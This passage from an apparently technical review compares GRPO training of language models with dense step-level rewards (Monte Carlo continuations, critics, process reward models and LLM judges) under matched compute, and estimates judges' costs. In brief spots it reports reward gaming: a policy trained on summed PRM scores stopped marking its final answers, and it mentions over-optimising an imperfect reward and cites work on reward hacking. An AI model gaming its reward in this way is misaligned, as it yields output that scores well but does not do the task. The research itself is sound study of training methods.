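After the same number of updates, the policy trained with the Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 points ahead of plain GRPO, which used only the outcome reward. After the same number of tokens, it was 14.3 points behind. Continuations took 91% of the Monte Carlo run's tokens, so it had made only 50 updates when plain GRPO had made 584.

At equal training time, the deficit was 7.8 points. It was smaller than at equal token counts because continuations take little GPU time per token. The policy never trains on them, and the software can generate them in large batches. With the same number of tokens, a run took 0.14 GPU-hours with the Monte Carlo reward and 0.43 without it.

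One remedy is to sample fewer continuations. The table shows how many percentage points the Monte Carlo reward was ahead of or behind plain GRPO over twelve new random seeds. Plain GRPO made 599 updates in these runs.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
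| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

One continuation per cut worked about as well per update as four, even though a single continuation gives a very crude estimate (0 or 1). With four per cut, the randomness of the continuations makes up only about 4% of the update's mean squared size, so extra samples could remove little noise.

The 14.3-point deficit is partly due to the length limit of 380 tokens. This limit cut off 73% of the untrained policy's solutions, so much of the early progress came from learning to finish within it, and 50 updates left little opportunity to learn this. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points. On three Qwen3 models, also with the 768-token limit and with three seeds each, it was 8 to 10 points.

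The time comparisons in the table also stop when the Monte Carlo run reaches its token budget, which is early in training. A further study used a longer limit, training with each dense reward for as long as plain GRPO took to use up its tokens. With four continuations per cut, the Monte Carlo reward was still 3.3 points behind plain GRPO. With one, it was 1.1 points behind, but the uncertainty range runs from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead, so that comparison is close to a tie. A variant that also trained on the continuations was 5.2 points behind because the extra training took so long.

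The fourth variant adapted VinePPO, an earlier method that also scores steps by sampling from them. The variant was 1.1 points behind GRPO, although VinePPO outperformed GRPO in its original experiments. Those experiments used nine samples per reasoning step and policies already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues changed both, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one.

### Scorers that need no continuations

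A learned critic uses much less compute. It predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations, using a simple regression refitted at every update. One version credits each segment with the change in the prediction, and the other subtracts the prediction from the final reward. At equal tokens, the first version ended 0.4 points behind plain GRPO and the second ended 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic added almost a quarter to training time, and at equal time the first was 1.2 points behind and the second 0.7 points behind. The critic was also inaccurate, with a squared error more than five times that of an estimate from four sampled continuations.

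The scorer closest to a judge was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a trained classifier. In a pilot with three seeds, Singh and colleagues used its step scores with a version of DeepSeekMath's summing rule and no answer check. The policy stopped marking its final answers, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for plain GRPO. Adding the outcome reward didn't help. PURE's runs with summed scores also collapsed early. When Singh and colleagues used the same PRM only as a baseline to subtract from the outcome reward, accuracy was almost the same as with plain GRPO, so the summing rule probably did more damage than the PRM's errors.

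### A gradient that points the right way

Training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes test a reward on a single batch first. They calculate the update the reward would produce and measure its cosine with an independent estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy, the direction in which accuracy rises fastest. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Before making this comparison, Singh and colleagues removed the part of each update that reweighting whole solutions could produce, leaving only what step-level credit adds.

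The Monte Carlo reward did very well, with an average cosine of 0.84. Shuffling the same credits among the tokens of each solution reduced the cosine to about zero.

The results were different in training. In a separate set of runs with 32 updates each, the team normalised the credits and multiplied them by a weight before adding them to the outcome advantage. Accuracy was within 3 points of plain GRPO with weights from 0.25 to 1, but 12.4 points lower with a weight of 5.

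In one high-weight run, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% with little change in the direction of the updates, as the cosine stayed above 0.96. But a cosine doesn't measure the size of an update, and a direction that helps for one small step can do harm over many large ones. The high-weight policy moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as the low-weight one, measured by KL divergence, and its choice of tokens became much more random. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with optimising an imperfect reward too hard. Larger updates alone don't seem to explain the damage, because at a weight of 4, the real credits gave a result 7.4 points worse than the shuffled ones.

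The test is also slightly circular. The estimate of the true gradient comes from sampled continuations too, so the high cosine similarity may partly reflect agreement between two samples of the same estimate.

A second test takes noise and cost into account. If u is the update and h the estimated gradient of accuracy, its efficiency is

(mean of u·h)² / mean of |u|².

The Monte Carlo reward with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The per-token test ranked the three versions correctly, but its predictions of final accuracy were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for every reward, including the critics. Those errors are as large as most of the gains such a test would be meant to detect.

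### Spending the compute on better problems

GRPO gets no learning signal from groups with uniform rewards. These groups are rarest when the policy solves a problem about half the time, so the team also tried selecting problems near that success rate. For each update, the critic predicted the policy's success rate on each of 24 problems. The policy then trained on the six closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random from the rest.

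At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B (54 seeds) and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B (60 seeds). At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. These small gains reappeared with new seeds and on 1,543 other MATH problems. Choosing at random from the same 24 problems didn't reproduce them. The other four models showed no clear gain on the same training problems.

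The share of groups containing both right and wrong answers rose by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but accuracy often didn't, even though that rise is the usual explanation for the method's gains. The method helped mainly where the policy would otherwise fail more often than it succeeded. In those settings, choosing problems with a success rate near 50% meant choosing easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six further tests. When the target success rate was 25% instead, the gain disappeared on both models.

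DAPO's rule of discarding groups whose solutions all get the same reward lost 1.8 points at equal tokens, because the discarded solutions still count toward the token total. A rule that needs less compute, and uses each problem's most recent group reward instead of a critic, gained 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Much of the benefit comes from faster learning early in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, the lead shrank from 1.9 to 0.5 points when training ran twice as long, and doubling plain GRPO's learning rate gained as much as choosing problems did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the learning rate throughout training hurt performance, but starting at double the rate and decaying to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point. A new reward can thus appear to help only because the baseline learns too slowly. This is a particular concern for CAPO, whose GRPO baseline is weak.

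### What carries over to judges

The same compute accounting applies to any scorer. A comparison with a judge should count the judge's compute, give plain GRPO the same total, and tune plain GRPO's learning rate first. The size of the deficits doesn't carry over to judges, because a judge uses a different amount of compute and provides different information.

*Rewarding Progress* found that scoring steps by the policy's own continuations gives the same expected update direction as the outcome reward. These scores can make an update less noisy, but so can sampling more solutions. A judge that knows more mathematics than the policy can supply information that the policy's own samples would not contain, however many were drawn. Each update could therefore help more, but the judge could also make errors that continuations don't.

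Problems that the policy always fails also need their own experiment. On a set of problems where 89% of groups had all right or all wrong answers, nearly always all wrong, the Monte Carlo reward did 4.3 points worse than plain GRPO over three seeds. When the policy can't solve a problem, continuations mostly fail whichever step they start from, so they provide little information about which steps were good. A judge doesn't need any continuation to succeed, so it might do better on such problems.

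It is also unclear whether the results hold for larger models, because the matched-compute runs with dense rewards covered only Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters on mathematics with numeric answers. In a separate set of 43 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, matched by number of updates, no dense-reward setting had a higher average gain than plain GRPO. Two single runs on a Phi-4 model did show gains, of 8 and 9 points.

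### A rough estimate of a judge's cost

The following estimate is the author's own, not a published result. It uses the counting rule in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), which counts a forward pass as one unit of computation and a backward pass as two. The computation in a pass is also roughly proportional to the network's number of parameters.

One unit of compute here is a forward pass of the policy over one solution. Generating the solution takes 1 unit and training on it takes 3, so plain GRPO takes 4 units per solution. If the judge is ten times the policy's size, which is about the ratio for the largest policy in CAPO, reading the solution takes another 10 units. If the judge also writes four critiques, each as long as the solution, that adds 40 more.

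| Scorer | Units per solution | Relative to plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 4 | 1 |
| Classifier of the policy's size | 5 | 1.25 |
| Judge of the policy's size, four critiques | 9 | 2.25 |
| Monte Carlo reward, four continuations per cut | 14 | 3.5 |
| Judge ten times the policy's size, one critique | 24 | 6 |
| Judge ten times the policy's size, four critiques | 54 | 13.5 |

In the Monte Carlo row, the estimated compute per update is 3.5 times that of plain GRPO. This is close to Singh and colleagues' timings, in which each update took about 3.8 times as long.

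A reward that makes each update take 13.5 times as much compute matches plain GRPO at equal compute only if it reaches the same result in at most 7% as many updates, or about 44 instead of 600. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, nearly 45% of groups early in training had no right answer. At that share, using the judge only in those groups would reduce the compute per update to 6.6 times that of plain GRPO.

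Classifiers look much better by this measure. PURE reached the outcome-only run's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. With a PRM the same size as the policy, it would use the same total compute as the outcome-only run if it needed 80% of the steps. RL Tango needed 60 steps instead of 200, so it saves compute if training and running the judge make each step use less than 3.3 times as much compute.

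Counting only generated tokens would understate the compute that a large judge uses. In the last row of the table, the judge writes four times as many tokens as the policy, and each token takes ten times as much compute. The estimate also omits the compute the judge uses to read the problem and any reference solution, and it measures compute rather than time or money.

### What judges have cost in practice

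*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training with a judge that scores each round of a search took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for standard GRPO. The paper describes this as a 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours rose by 66%. That is a factor of 1.66, still far below 13.5, partly because the judge, GPT-oss-120B, uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token.

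Other set-ups spend most of their time on judging. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), where a judge checks medical answers against lists of criteria, a typical GRPO step took 2,274 seconds, including 1,451 for judging and 107 for updating the policy. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) also found that judging took most of the time in its 26-hour runs, because every criterion needed a separate call to the judge. That judge ran on an outside company's hardware, so a count of the team's own GPU-hours would leave out the judging.

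Training time also depends on how much the judge reads and where it runs. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter judge that scored one answer to each of 128 questions added about 80 seconds per training step. *Range-GRPO* (2026) ran its judge on the same four GPUs as the policy and finished in 16.3 hours, about as long as a method that used a fifth GPU for a separate reward model.

For agents that work over many turns, using a judge may take less compute than sampling continuations. *PAIR* (2026) estimates that having a judge score every step would take 2.8 GPU-hours in a small training run and 107 in a large one, while sampling four continuations per step would take tens of GPU-hours or more in the small run and thousands in the large one. The paper proposes its own scorer that uses less compute, but it is plausible that sampling takes more compute than judging, since each continuation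 has to run through the rest of the task.

Some studies match compute between two methods that both use a judge, but they don't give plain GRPO the compute that the judge used. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge, combined with a change to the training objective, gave the same performance as a 4-billion-parameter judge without it, in 84 minutes instead of 88. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of turning a judge's verdicts on whole answers into rewards, and found that policies improved when the judge spent more compute on its comparisons. This is another reason to count the judge's compute.
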